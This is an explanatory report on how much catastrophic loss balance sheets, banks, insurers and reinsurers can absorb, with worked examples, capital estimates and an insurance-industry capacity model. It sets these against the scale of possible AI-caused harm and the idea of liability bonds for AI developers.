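# How much loss insurers, companies, governments and the world can absorb, compared with civilization-scale harm

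## What it takes for a balance sheet to absorb a loss

Loss-absorbing capacity is the largest loss that the owner of a balance sheet can pay without defaulting. A bond, an insurance policy or a court's award of damages is worth no more than the capital behind it. This limit has become a practical matter for artificial intelligence. A law might require an AI developer, or an AI agent (a program that acts for its user with little supervision), to post a bond, meaning money that it puts up in advance and forfeits if it causes harm. Such a bond could cover the worst harm the system could do only if that much capital exists.

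Balance sheets can absorb the losses from ordinary accidents. They may not be able to absorb civilization-scale harm, meaning harm that kills a large share of humanity or permanently destroys most of its output. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, hold hundreds of billions of dollars in capital, and the wealth of the whole world is hundreds of trillions.

Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a large enough catastrophe would leave AI companies "judgment-proof", a legal term for having fewer assets than the damages one could owe. Victims or taxpayers would then bear the remaining losses. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the same arithmetic holds for any company.

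### Who bears the loss

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes on a given day. Equity, the owners' share, is the assets minus the debts. For example, a company with assets of 100 and debts of 80 has equity of 20. Suppose its assets fall by 15 in one case and by 30 in another.

| | Before | Loss of 15 | Loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 70 |
| Debts | 80 | 80 | 80 |
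| Equity | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Owners lose | | 15 | 20 |
| Lenders lose | | 0 | 10 |

The company can absorb a loss of up to 20, the value of its owners' stake. The loss of 15 falls entirely on the owners, leaving them with 5, and the company carries on. The loss of 30 uses up their 20 and leaves 10 over. Limited liability means that shareholders owe nothing beyond their stake, so the lenders bear the last 10 and get back 70 on a debt of 80.

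An award of damages adds a debt instead of removing an asset. If a court orders the same company to pay 30, its assets are still 100 but it now owes 110. What the victims receive depends on the order in which creditors are paid. If lenders have first claim on all the assets, they take their 80 and the victims get 20. If everyone ranks equally, each creditor gets about 91 cents on the dollar, and the victims collect about 27 of their 30. Victims can therefore count on receiving up to the value of the company's equity even when they are paid last. In a bankruptcy they may get more, at the lenders' expense, but never more than the company's assets. With an award of 300 and equal ranking, they would collect about 79.

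A big balance sheet can therefore have very little capacity to absorb losses. The *Final Report* (2011) of the Independent Commission on Banking, a UK inquiry set up after the financial crisis, compares two banks that each have assets of 100, one with equity of 10 and the other with equity of 5. A fall of 6 in the value of the assets would leave the first bank solvent and the second insolvent.

Equity is a source of funds, not an asset, which is why *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns against saying that banks "hold" capital. The company in the example has already spent its owners' 20 on buildings, computers or loans to other people. To pay a victim, it has to use what cash it has, sell something or borrow.

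### Where the term comes from

The phrase "loss-absorbing capacity" came into common use through the bank rules that regulators wrote after 2008. The Independent Commission on Banking found that banks had too little equity and that their debt did not absorb further losses once the equity was gone. Bank assets had grown to around forty times equity, twice the historical norm, so a 2.5 percent fall in asset values was enough to wipe out the owners' stake. Bondholders could lose money only if the bank went into insolvency. Governments feared that an insolvency would interrupt payments and spread to other banks, so they put in public money, and most creditors escaped losses.

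The Commission's remedy included debt that can absorb a loss without a disorderly insolvency. It counted three things as "primary loss-absorbing capacity": equity, other regulatory capital, and "bail-in bonds" with at least twelve months left to run. When a bank fails, the authorities can write these bonds down or convert them into shares.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed an international rule in response to a 2013 call from the G20 leaders (FSB 2014). The final version, *Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Principles and Term Sheet* (FSB 2015), applies to the banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system. According to the BIS's *TLAC* (2017), the rule is meant to ensure that holders of debt and equity, rather than public funds, absorb losses. The minimum began at 16 percent of risk-weighted assets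 (assets scaled by how risky they are) and rose to 18 percent in 2022. Debt counts towards it only if it is long-term and "not repayable on demand or at short notice" (FSB 2015), because creditors who can withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble don't absorb losses.

If the company in the worked example is a bank, its debt of 80 might consist of 60 in deposits and 20 in bail-in bonds. A loss of 30 would then wipe out the equity and half the bonds, but depositors would lose nothing. Bank regulators would count the bonds as well as the equity of 20, and so put the bank's capacity to absorb losses at 40.

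That wider count does not carry over to most other companies. Their bonds take losses only through default, the event that loss-absorbing capacity is supposed to prevent, so equity is the better measure for them. Catastrophe bonds, which insurers use, are an exception because their holders lose principal to the issuer if a defined disaster occurs. Bail-in debt also differs from a bond for AI harm, which would have to pay cash to third parties. Regulators designed bail-ins to keep a bank running, and a bail-in rebuilds the bank's equity but, as the Independent Commission on Banking notes, provides no new funding.

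### Headline capital and deliverable capital

Headline capital is the capital a firm, industry or country reports before a catastrophe. Deliverable capital is the part that can reach the victims of a given loss.

A bank can lose only part of its required equity and stay open. Under the Basel III rules, the international standard for bank capital, a bank needs equity of at least 7 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Of this, 4.5 percentage points are a hard minimum, and a bank that falls below it is no longer viable. Only the other 2.5 points can absorb losses while the bank stays open, and a bank that uses them faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* announces reforms to make such buffers, which are meant to absorb losses, more usable.

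European insurance supervisors ask similar questions about groups of companies. Under the rule in *Availability at group level of the eligible own funds of related undertakings*, from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, they consider whether capital in one company can absorb every type of loss anywhere in the group, whether the law restricts its transfer, and whether it could become available within nine months. The rule covers only insurance groups, but its questions can be broadened to apply to any balance sheet, and they lead to four tests.

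The capital that could absorb a loss may already be committed to other risks. An insurer writes many policies against the same equity because it reasonably expects only a few to produce claims in any one year. Equity that backs a policy for AI harm also backs policies for hurricanes and car crashes, and the insurer must keep enough to pay those claims too. This works when losses occur separately, but fails when a catastrophe triggers claims on many policies at once. Supervisors may also never treat some capital as available to the rest of an insurance group, and EIOPA's list of such capital includes restricted items in ring-fenced funds, which serve particular policyholders.

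Even uncommitted capital helps only if victims have a legal claim to it. They normally cannot claim shareholders' personal wealth, and often cannot claim a sister company's money. The Bank of England says a company that issues subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind other debts) or preference shares would not normally be legally obliged to cover losses at related insurers. Bank regulators faced the same problem across borders. The FSB's *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019) stresses that resources must be "at the right location(s)" within a group. The standard requires a global bank's large foreign subsidiaries to hold 75 to 90 percent of the loss-absorbing capacity they would need on their own, because a local regulator may not trust a foreign parent to send money in a crisis.

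The third test is whether the capital keeps its value after the event. Equity is the difference between assets and liabilities, and both are usually much larger than it is, so a small fall in asset prices can remove a large share of it. If a disaster takes a tenth off the assets in the example, they fall from 100 to 90 and equity falls from 20 to 10, so half the capacity is gone before anyone files a claim. The accounts may not show this loss. Farag and colleagues point out that banks carry some loans at more than their market value, in which case reported equity overstates the ability to absorb losses.

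Last, the owner must be able to turn the capital into payment in time. A company can own more than it owes and still default if it cannot sell its assets by the day a bill is due. Farag and colleagues call this cash-flow insolvency, as distinct from balance-sheet insolvency, where debts exceed assets. Each worsens the other, since a seller in a hurry accepts a low price, which reduces equity. Central banks can interrupt this cycle by lending against good assets that nobody will buy in time, but they cannot restore the value of an asset that the catastrophe has destroyed.

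An invented example shows how the tests compound. The company with equity of 20 loses 5 percent of its assets in an event, which leaves equity of 15. It must keep 6 of that for its other obligations, and another 4 is in a subsidiary that owes the victims nothing. The remaining 5 includes 2 in property that will take years to sell. That leaves 3 of the reported 20 to pay the victims in time to be of use.

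### Wealth, income and the difference between moving a loss and undoing it

Wealth is a stock, an amount that exists on a given date, and appears on a balance sheet. Income is a flow, an amount per year, and appears on an income statement. Both are measured in dollars, which makes them easy to confuse, and estimates of what a company or a country "could pay" often mix the two.

Suppose the company with equity of 20 also earns 4 a year. It cannot pay a loss of 24 today, but over two and a half years it might pay a loss of 30 in full, if its creditors wait and the event does not reduce its earnings. Adding future profits to a company's market capitalization (its share price times the number of shares) would count those profits twice, because investors have already paid for them in the share price.

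Income can cover the losses that people foresee. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of a hundred people and expects five of them to default. Ignoring its other costs, it breaks even by charging just over 5 percent interest. Insurance premiums cover expected claims in much the same way. Capital is meant to cover losses beyond the expected amount. There is no record from which to estimate the expected loss from a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

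Paying for a loss also does not undo the damage. When an insurer pays for a burnt house, the cost passes from the homeowner to the insurer, and the builders and timber used to rebuild it are not available for anything else. The Independent Commission on Banking said that the risks of banking likewise "have to sit somewhere".

Moving a loss to others is still very useful, because a loss that would ruin one family hardly affects ten thousand shareholders who split it. It can also prevent further damage. The Commission judged that the cut in lending by weakened banks after 2008 cost the economy significantly more than the bailouts had. But a transfer requires someone outside the damage who still has resources to give. A country can turn to others after an earthquake, while the world as a whole has nobody outside it to cover its losses.

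Deaths are even harder to absorb. Economists can value them in money using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. Paying that amount may support the survivors, but it does not reverse the loss.

### Billions, trillions, quadrillions

Capital and harm differ so much in size that it helps to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A billion is 10⁹, a trillion 10¹² and a quadrillion 10¹⁵, so each step is a factor of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude. The words sound alike, which makes the differences easy to miss. Divided among the world's roughly eight billion people, a billion dollars is about 12 cents each, a trillion is $125 and a quadrillion is $125,000.

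The costs of recent disasters already span a little over three orders of magnitude. Trout puts the cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion worldwide, and that of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone, about 1,600 times as much.

These comparisons can be useful even when the estimates are quite inaccurate. If an estimate of capital is wrong by a factor of two, the measured gap between capital and harm changes by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Closing a gap of three orders of magnitude by raising more capital would require doubling the total about ten times.

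## Capital held by insurers and reinsurers

Insurers and reinsurers are in business to pay for disasters, so a large loss usually draws on their capital first. That capital is difficult to measure because several companies each promise to pay only part of a large loss.

### The path of a large claim

Suppose a hurricane damages 10,000 houses that one company insures, and repairs cost $220,000 per house, or $2.2 billion in all. The figures are invented, but insurers commonly arrange their cover in this order.

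Each homeowner pays the first $20,000 of damage, the deductible. Together, the deductibles cover $200 million, leaving $2 billion in claims. Each policy also has a limit, here $400,000, and the homeowner bears any damage beyond it.

The primary insurer, which sold the policies, pays the next $300 million from its own money. This share is called its retention, and an insurer tries to set it low enough that paying it won't seriously harm its equity. Suncorp, an Australian insurer, had a maximum retention of A$350 million per event when storms hit eastern Australia in late 2023, according to S&P Global (2024). Most catastrophe losses stay with the primary insurer. Asia Insurance Post reports an estimate by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter that reinsurers bore 11 percent of the $121 billion in insured catastrophe losses in 2025, compared with 20 percent before they tightened their terms in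 2023.

The reinsurer in the example has agreed to pay up to $1 billion above the retention. It has no duty to pay more, however much capital it has. It owes this money to the insurer, and homeowners normally have no claim on the reinsurer. The insurer owes the homeowners whether or not the reinsurer pays.

Reinsurers also buy reinsurance, which is called retrocession. In this example, the reinsurer owes $1 billion, keeps the first $600 million of the loss and passes the other $400 million to a second reinsurer. If the second reinsurer fails, the first still owes the full $1 billion. Retrocession is often sold by other reinsurers, so a loss can pass between companies and still stay within the same group.

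The insurer also arranged a catastrophe bond that pays up to $400 million once claims pass $1.3 billion. Its outside cover therefore ends at $1.7 billion, and it must pay the last $300 million of claims itself. It has spent $300 million of its $500 million in equity on its retention, so it can pay another $200 million before it is insolvent. That leaves $100 million unpaid, or $10,000 per house.

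In the United States, a state guaranty fund would cover this shortfall up to a cap, commonly $300,000 per claim. Guaranty funds pay claims that failed insurers owe, and get most of the money by charging the surviving insurers.

| Who pays | What limits the payment | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | Deductible of $20,000 each | 200 |
| Primary insurer | Retention | 300 |
| Reinsurer | Contract limit of 1,000, less retrocession | 600 |
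| Second reinsurer | Retrocession limit | 400 |
| Catastrophe bondholders | Principal of the bond | 400 |
| Primary insurer again | What remains of its equity | 200 |
| Guaranty fund | Cap per claim and yearly levy | 100 |
| Total | | 2,200 |

If the storm did twice as much damage, repairs would cost $440,000 per house and every claim would reach the policy limit, for a total of $4 billion. The reinsurers and bondholders would still pay $1.4 billion and the insurer $500 million, so the guaranty fund's share would rise from $100 million to $2.1 billion. States limit what a fund can charge insurers each year, often to about 2 percent of premiums. If the surviving insurers collect $10 billion a year in premiums, the fund can raise $200 million a year, and it would need more than ten years to pay unless it borrowed or the state government helped.

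### How a catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer buy cover from investors instead of from a reinsurer. The insurer, called the sponsor, arranges for a separate company to sell the bonds, for example $400 million of them. That company puts the cash in a trust that holds safe assets such as US Treasury bills, and signs a contract to pay the sponsor if a defined disaster occurs. In return, the sponsor pays a premium, which goes to the investors along with the interest on the trust's assets. If Treasury bills yield 4 percent and the premium is 6 percent of the principal, investors earn 10 percent, or $40 million a year. The bond typically runs for about three years. If a qualifying disaster happens in that time, some or all of the principal goes to the sponsor. Otherwise, the investors get their $400 million back.

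The contract has to say exactly what counts as a disaster. Under an indemnity trigger, the payment depends on the sponsor's own claims. The bond in the example starts to pay when claims reach $1.3 billion and runs out at $1.7 billion. If claims are L billion dollars, investors lose this share of their principal:

share lost = (L − 1.3) / (1.7 − 1.3), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Claims of $1.5 billion would therefore cost them half their money.

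Other bonds use a measure the sponsor does not control, such as an estimate of insured losses across the industry, a physical reading like wind speed (a parametric trigger), or the output of a computer model both sides agreed on in advance. A parametric bond can pay within weeks, while an indemnity bond has to wait for the sponsor to work out its claims. The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment does not match the loss. For example, a storm can destroy a town while the wind speed at the nearest gauge stays just below the threshold, so the bond does not pay.

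The money behind a catastrophe bond is already in a trust and backs only one contract, so it is more dependable than the same amount of a reinsurer's equity. But it can pay only for the disaster named in the contract. A bond for Florida hurricanes would pay nothing for a Japanese earthquake, a cyberattack or harm from AI.

Catastrophe bonds are one form of alternative capital, which is investors' money that backs reinsurance directly. Another is the sidecar, in which investors take a share of a particular reinsurer's premiums and claims. Alternative capital mostly covers property damage from natural disasters. According to Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026), it is beginning to extend into casualty insurance, which includes cover for harm that policyholders do to others.

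### Estimates of the total

The best-known estimates of reinsurance capital come from brokers, which earn commissions by arranging reinsurance. Aon put the total at a record $800 billion in mid-2026, including $144.5 billion of alternative capital (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*). Gallagher Re's estimate for the same date is $688 billion.

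The two brokers' estimates were further apart for the end of 2025. The figures below come from Gallin (2026), *New highs for traditional & alternative takes global reinsurer capital to record $785bn*, and Bolivar (2026), *Reinsurers face pricing pressure after capital climbs to $648 billion*.

| End of 2025 ($ billion) | Aon | Gallagher Re | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional capital | 649 | 513 | 136 |
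| Alternative capital | 136 | 135 | 1 |
| Total | 785 | 648 | 137 |

Nearly all the disagreement is about traditional capital, which is mainly the equity of reinsurance companies. Many of these companies also sell ordinary insurance, and the same equity backs both businesses, so an estimate depends on how much of that equity the broker counts as reinsurance capital. Aon's *Q3 Global Reinsurance Trends* (2021) describes Aon's estimate as "a broad measure of the capital available for insurers to trade risk". Gallagher Re counts "dedicated" reinsurance capital, which suggests a narrower definition.

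Small changes in such definitions can greatly change the total. Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2023) counted all of a large group's capital if the group got at least 10 percent of its premiums from reinsurance, and otherwise counted only a share of the capital proportional to those premiums. A group with $50 billion of capital would have added $50 billion to the total if 10 percent of its premiums came from reinsurance, but only about $4.5 billion if 9 percent did.

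Gallagher Re appears to have narrowed its definition since then. Its *Reinsurance Market Report* (2025) estimated capital at $805 billion in mid-2025, higher than Aon's figures for both the start and end of that year. Insurance Business' *Gallagher sees January 2026 renewals tilt toward cedants on pricing and structure* reported that Gallagher Re then projected $838 billion for the end of 2025. But the full-year edition of Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* (2026) gave a figure of $648 billion and described it as an 11 percent increase on the year before. The only plausible explanation is that Gallagher Re changed what it counts. One guess, based only on the numbers, is that it dropped most of the capital of National Indemnity, an insurer and reinsurer owned by Berkshire Hathaway. National Indemnity had $207 billion at the end of 2022, about a third of Gallagher Re's total at the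 time, so removing it would produce a fall of roughly the right size.

The difference between the brokers' estimates, $785 billion and $648 billion, hardly matters for comparisons with civilization-scale harm, because it is less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. Growth since 2014 also matters little. Aon's estimate was $570 billion in mid-2014, according to Insurance Journal (2014), so the total has risen by about 40 percent in twelve years, without adjusting for inflation.

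Primary insurers have more capital than reinsurers. US property and casualty insurers cover things like houses, cars and legal liability, but not lives. In *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses*, Desjardins and Dionne (2025) find that 1,753 of these insurers had total equity of $1.23 trillion in 2023, up from $1.11 trillion in 2020.

There is no reliable worldwide figure for the same kind of company. The closest is in the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Global Insurance Market Report* (2025), which puts insurers' assets at $42 trillion and their liabilities at $37 trillion at the end of 2024. The difference is about $5 trillion, though with both figures rounded to the nearest trillion it could be anywhere from $4 trillion to $6 trillion. It also includes life insurers, whose capital backs pensions, savings and death benefits.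 The $5 trillion is best read as a rough upper limit on the capital the industry reports. A 12 percent fall in assets, with no change in liabilities, would eliminate it.

### Why the totals cannot simply be added

Adding Aon's $800 billion to the US insurers' $1.23 trillion gives about $2 trillion, but this can count some capital twice. National Indemnity is both a US property and casualty insurer and a reinsurer, so its $207 billion of equity, about a sixth of the US figure, can appear in both totals. The same problem arises at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates sell insurance and reinsurance. Gallagher Re left the syndicates out of its 2023 report because many of the reinsurers it had already counted supply the syndicates' capital.

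Even with the overlap removed, the sum would not measure what victims could collect. Suppose the reinsurer in the hurricane example has equity of $5 billion, so that it and the primary insurer have $5.5 billion between them. Their contract limits the reinsurer's payment to $1 billion, so together they could pay at most $1.5 billion towards this storm, leaving out the catastrophe bond and the retrocession. The reinsurer's other $4 billion is there for other clients.

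Insurers also use reinsurance in place of equity, since an insurer that passes on its largest losses needs less capital of its own. *Beyond the Basics*, a presentation from the Griffith Insurance Education Foundation, lists this among the main reasons to buy reinsurance. The insurer's equity then depends on the reinsurer's. After a disaster, the money due from reinsurers is one of the insurer's largest assets, and if a reinsurer fails, it loses value just when the insurer has to pay its customers.

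### Why this capital is already in use

The insurer in the example has $500 million of equity but has promised up to $400,000 on each of 10,000 houses, a total of $4 billion. Equity has to cover only the claims that premiums do not. Insurance would be far more expensive if companies had to hold a dollar of equity for every dollar they might owe. The US insurers that Desjardins and Dionne studied had $633 billion of losses in 2023, about half their equity. If claims in such a year were 10 percent higher than premiums allowed for, the extra $63 billion would use up about 5 percent of that equity. How much of the equity could pay for a single catastrophe depends on how the losses are divided among companies. Economists estimate this with an industry response function.

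Regulators set a minimum level of capital by deciding how rare a loss an insurer must be able to survive. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, that is a loss so large that the insurer should expect to exceed it in only one year out of 200. If X is the fall in the insurer's net assets over the next year, the requirement is the amount C for which

P(X > C) = 0.005

Over ten years, an insurer with exactly this much capital has about a 5 percent chance of a loss that exceeds it, if each year is independent. The formula also does not account for how large losses beyond C could be, so two insurers can face the same requirement even if one would lose slightly more than C in its worst years and the other a hundred times C. The probability of exceeding C comes from models that rely heavily on records of past losses.

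An insurer that falls below the requirement has two months to give its supervisor a recovery plan. If it falls below a second, lower minimum and cannot quickly recover, it loses its licence. The leading European reinsurers had on average 265 percent of their required capital in 2024, according to Insurance Business' *Global reinsurer capital rises amid strong earnings and investments*. A one-in-200-year loss would have left them with about 165 percent, if the requirement stayed the same.

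Credit ratings can constrain reinsurers more tightly than the law does. An insurer may wait years to collect on a reinsurance contract, so it wants a reinsurer with a strong rating, and many contracts let it cancel or demand collateral if the rating falls too far. Suppose a reinsurer has equity of $5 billion and needs $4 billion to keep its rating. After a loss of $1.5 billion it can still pay every claim, but its clients may leave and it may not find new ones. Even if it stops selling cover, it will go on paying old claims, so victims of the disaster can still collect. But the need to keep its rating reduces capacity before any disaster happens, because managers who want to stay in business will try to avoid any loss above $1 billion and so will sell less cover against any single event than their equity could support.

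Rating agencies count more than equity as capital. The measure S&P Global Ratings uses in *Capitalization Remains A Pillar Of Strength For Global Reinsurers* (2018) also includes some debt and part of the value of life insurance business that does not appear on the balance sheet. Hybrid securities (a mix of debt and equity) and senior debt made up about 13 percent of this measure for the top 20 reinsurers in 2017. That year's catastrophes wiped out most of those companies' earnings and reduced the capital of some. S&P is now more confident, and in *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* it expects nearly all of the 20 reinsurers it follows to keep enough capital for their ratings even after natural catastrophe losses of a size expected once in 250 years.

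Reinsurers currently have some spare capital. Traditional reinsurance capital has grown by 50 percent since the end of 2022, while revenue has grown by only 20 percent, Michael van Wegen of Gallagher Re told Jimenez-Sanchez (2026) in *Capital redeployment a big challenge for reinsurers in 2026*. Gallagher Re estimates that the sector could absorb an extra $50–75 billion of insured losses in 2026, on top of normal catastrophe losses in the second half, and still earn the return its shareholders require, Wells (2026) reports in *Reinsurance industry remains in a position of ‘exceptional’ financial strength*. Reinsurers could lose much more beyond that before becoming insolvent. But van Wegen expects them to pay shareholders around 60 percent of their earnings, up from 51 percent in 2025, and claimants normally cannot recover that money.

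Capital can also shrink without a disaster. Aon's estimate of reinsurers' capital fell from $675 billion to $575 billion in 2022, mainly because of unrealized losses on investments, according to Abbe (2025), in *Task Force on Homeowners and Commercial Property Insurance*. Gallagher Re argues that the accounts made the damage look worse than it was. Interest rates had risen, which reduces the present value of an insurer's future claims as well as the value of its bonds, and three of Europe's four largest reinsurers ended the year with better regulatory solvency. If a catastrophe pushed down asset prices without raising interest rates, the present value of claims would not fall to offset the loss. Reinsurers also can't count on investors to replace lost capital quickly. In 2022 they raised almost no new equity, even though the price of reinsurance had risen sharply.

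## How much of insurers' capital a single catastrophe can reach

Suppose three insurers each have capital of 100, and a storm produces claims of 150. Together they have twice the capital needed to pay the claims, but how much the victims receive depends on which insurers sold the policies.

| How the claims fall | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on each insurer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
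| 120 on A, 20 on B, 10 on C | 100 | 20 | 10 | 130 |
| 150 on A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the last case, A's customers are left 50 short while B and C still have all of their 200. The customers have no claim on that money, because their contracts are with A. *Insurers' Ability to Pay Catastrophe Claims* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the industry's total capital a fairly crude measure of its ability to pay, because claims are paid by individual companies rather than by the industry as a whole.

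For insurers to pay out all their capital, each one's share of the claims also has to match its share of the capital. If A had 200 and B and C had 50 each, the total would still be 300. Claims of 80 on each insurer would come to 240, but B and C could pay only 50 each, so the three would pay 180.

### Borch's condition

In 1962 the economist Karl Borch worked out how risk-averse insurers would divide their risks if they could trade policies with each other at no cost. They would keep trading until each held a fixed share of the whole industry's claims. In the example, each insurer would own a third of every policy, so a loss of 150 would cost each 50 wherever the storm struck. The industry would then pay claims like a single company, until all of its premiums and capital were gone.

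In *Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?*, Cummins, Doherty and Lo extended this result to companies with limited liability. They showed that the industry can pay the most when every insurer's claims, after reinsurance, rise and fall exactly in step with the industry's total. They defined the industry's capacity as the resources it can deliver given a total loss of a certain size, which is deliverable capital measured for a whole industry.

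Real insurers do not meet Borch's condition, mainly because trading risks is expensive. *A Re-examination of the U.S. Insurance Market's Capacity to Pay Catastrophe Losses* (Dionne and Desjardins, 2022) cites an estimate that, on average over about a decade, insurers paid $165 for reinsurance to cover every $100 of expected claims. Many insurers therefore keep risks concentrated in a few states. Insurers also differ in how much capital they hold relative to their risks.

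### What one insurer would pay

To estimate how far the industry falls short of the ideal, Cummins and colleagues calculate what each insurer would pay on average if the whole industry's claims came to L, and then add up the results. The calculation uses four facts about the insurer:

- μ, its expected claims in a year, which its premiums cover
- Q, its capital
- σ, the standard deviation of its claims, which measures how much they vary from year to year
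- ρ, the correlation between its claims and the industry's, which is 1 if the two always move together and 0 if they are unrelated

It also uses M and S, the mean and standard deviation of the industry's total claims.

The most the insurer can pay is μ + Q. If the industry's claims turn out to be L, the insurer's own claims will on average be

m = μ + ρ × (σ / S) × (L − M)

They could be higher or lower than this, because the industry's total does not settle which companies were hit. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of

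s = σ × √(1 − ρ²)

The next step is to measure how far the insurer's resources exceed its likely claims, in units of that uncertainty:

C = (μ + Q − m) / s

If claims follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the insurer's expected payment is

R = (μ + Q) − s × [C × N(C) + n(C)]

N(C) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below C, and n(C) is the height of its bell curve at C. The subtracted term is the money the insurer can expect to have left after paying claims, counting cases where it fails as zero.

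For example, suppose each of the three insurers has expected claims of 100, with a standard deviation of 50, and capital of 100. The industry pays 300 in a normal year and could pay at most 600. A catastrophe adds 240, bringing total claims to 540. Because the insurers are identical, each can expect claims of 180 and has 200 to pay them.

If ρ is 0.6, then s is 40 and C is 0.5. On average, each insurer pays 172 of its 200 and has 28 left. Together they pay 516 of the 540. They fall 24 short, despite starting with 60 more than they needed, because sometimes one insurer's claims exceed 200 while another has money left over.

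| Correlation with the industry | Expected payment per insurer | Paid by all three, out of 540 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 172 | 516 |
| 0.8 | 175 | 526 |
| 1.0 | 180 | 540 |

More volatile claims, by contrast, reduce what insurers pay. With a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 100 instead of 50, each insurer would pay only 157. This is because insurers have limited liability. An insurer whose claims are far below 200 keeps the difference, but one whose claims are far above 200 pays 200 and fails. Dionne and Desjardins compare this to an option, since the owners can hand over the company's resources and owe nothing more. The option is worth more to the owners, and costs policyholders more, when claims are less predictable.

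Higher correlation lets the industry pay more of the claims from a given disaster, but the formula takes the total loss as given and covers only how it is divided among insurers. This result doesn't contradict supervisors' usual worry about losses that strike many companies at once, because higher correlation also makes a large total more likely. In the example, raising ρ from 0.6 to 1 while each insurer's volatility stays at 50 increases the industry's standard deviation from 90 to 150. The chance of total claims above 540 rises from about 0.4 percent to about 5 percent.

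Insurers can get the benefit without this drawback by sharing the policies they already have. Sharing changes who pays for a storm but not the total loss, so if each insurer takes a third of every policy, the industry's standard deviation stays at 90 while each insurer's falls to 30. The correlation between their losses is then 1.

### Estimates for US insurers

Desjardins and Dionne applied this method to the annual statements that US property and casualty insurers file with regulators. Their main sample for 2023 consists of 1,445 companies that have ten years of continuous records and together hold $1.21 trillion in equity. They first removed the upward trend in claims, because most insurers' claims grow along with the economy, which would make their losses look more correlated than they are. Removing the trend lowered the average correlation in 2023 from 0.55 to 0.36.

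They then calculated what the companies could pay after catastrophes of different sizes. The results for all companies in the main sample are:

| Year | $100 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion | $400 billion | $500 billion | $600 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 93.3% | 81.3% | 70.9% | 62.2% | | |
| 2005 | 95.3% | 85.1% | 74.3% | 65.0% | | |
| 2014 | 98.5% | 94.6% | 87.8% | 80.5% | | |
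| 2020 | 99.5% | 97.7% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| 2023 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 92.7% | 89.6% | 86.5% |

Desjardins and Dionne's percentages are shares of all claims in a year, including car crashes and kitchen fires, most of which insurers would pay in any case. Desjardins and Dionne describe the 98.2 percent for 2023 as the share of a $200 billion loss that the industry could cover, but they give the same figure for a total industry loss of $860 billion, which is $660 billion of ordinary claims plus the $200 billion catastrophe.

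After a $600 billion catastrophe, total claims would be $1,260 billion, and insurers would be unable to pay 13.5 percent of that, or $170 billion. They could have paid every claim without the catastrophe, so the whole shortfall is due to it and equals 28 percent of its cost. The table below gives the same conversion for the other sizes, using the 2023 results.

| Catastrophe ($ billion) | All claims ($ billion) | Unpaid ($ billion) | Unpaid as a share of the catastrophe | Extra claims paid ($ billion) |
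|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 760 | 2 | 2% | 98 |
| 200 | 860 | 15 | 8% | 185 |
| 300 | 960 | 40 | 13% | 260 |
| 400 | 1,060 | 77 | 19% | 323 |
| 500 | 1,160 | 121 | 24% | 379 |
| 600 | 1,260 | 170 | 28% | 430 |

The victims of the catastrophe might share the shortfall with other policyholders, because when an insurer fails, a customer with a crashed car is as much a creditor as one with a destroyed house. The conversion is slightly uncertain because the companies in the sample had ordinary claims of $627 billion, not $660 billion. Using the lower figure would reduce the $170 billion to $166 billion.

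Insurers would thus pay about $430 billion in a $600 billion catastrophe, or 36 percent of their equity. Another $780 billion would remain in companies that had paid everything they owed. Each additional $100 billion of losses also takes less of insurers' capital than the one before. An increase from $100 billion to $200 billion adds about $86 billion to what insurers pay, while an increase from $500 billion to $600 billion adds about $50 billion.

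The estimates depend somewhat on the data used. With two alternative samples, Desjardins and Dionne find that insurers could pay about 87 percent of all claims after a $500 billion catastrophe, compared with 89.6 percent in the main sample, leaving $150 billion or more unpaid instead of $121 billion. Treating companies under the same owner as a single insurer raises the 2023 figure for a $600 billion catastrophe from 86.5 to 88.7 percent. This assumes that the companies would support each other, but a parent company may have no legal duty to rescue a subsidiary.

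Relative to its size, the insurance industry became only a little better at paying for a large catastrophe between 1997 and 2023. In the first table, insurers could pay 93.3 percent of all claims after a $100 billion catastrophe in 1997 and 99.8 percent in 2023, but the industry grew a great deal in between. A $100 billion catastrophe was about half of a year's ordinary claims in 1997. The equivalent in 2023 would be $330 billion, and the table implies that insurers could pay about 95 percent of all claims after a catastrophe of that size.

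Two changes since 1997 have opposite effects on how much of insurers' capital a single catastrophe can reach. Insurers' claims have become more closely correlated with the industry's, with the average correlation, after removing the trend, rising from 0.13 to 0.36. But capital has become more concentrated. The largest company had 10 percent of the industry's equity in 1997 and 18 percent, or $226 billion, in 2023. That company is almost certainly National Indemnity, and a catastrophe that produced few claims on its policies would leave nearly a fifth of the industry's capital untouched.

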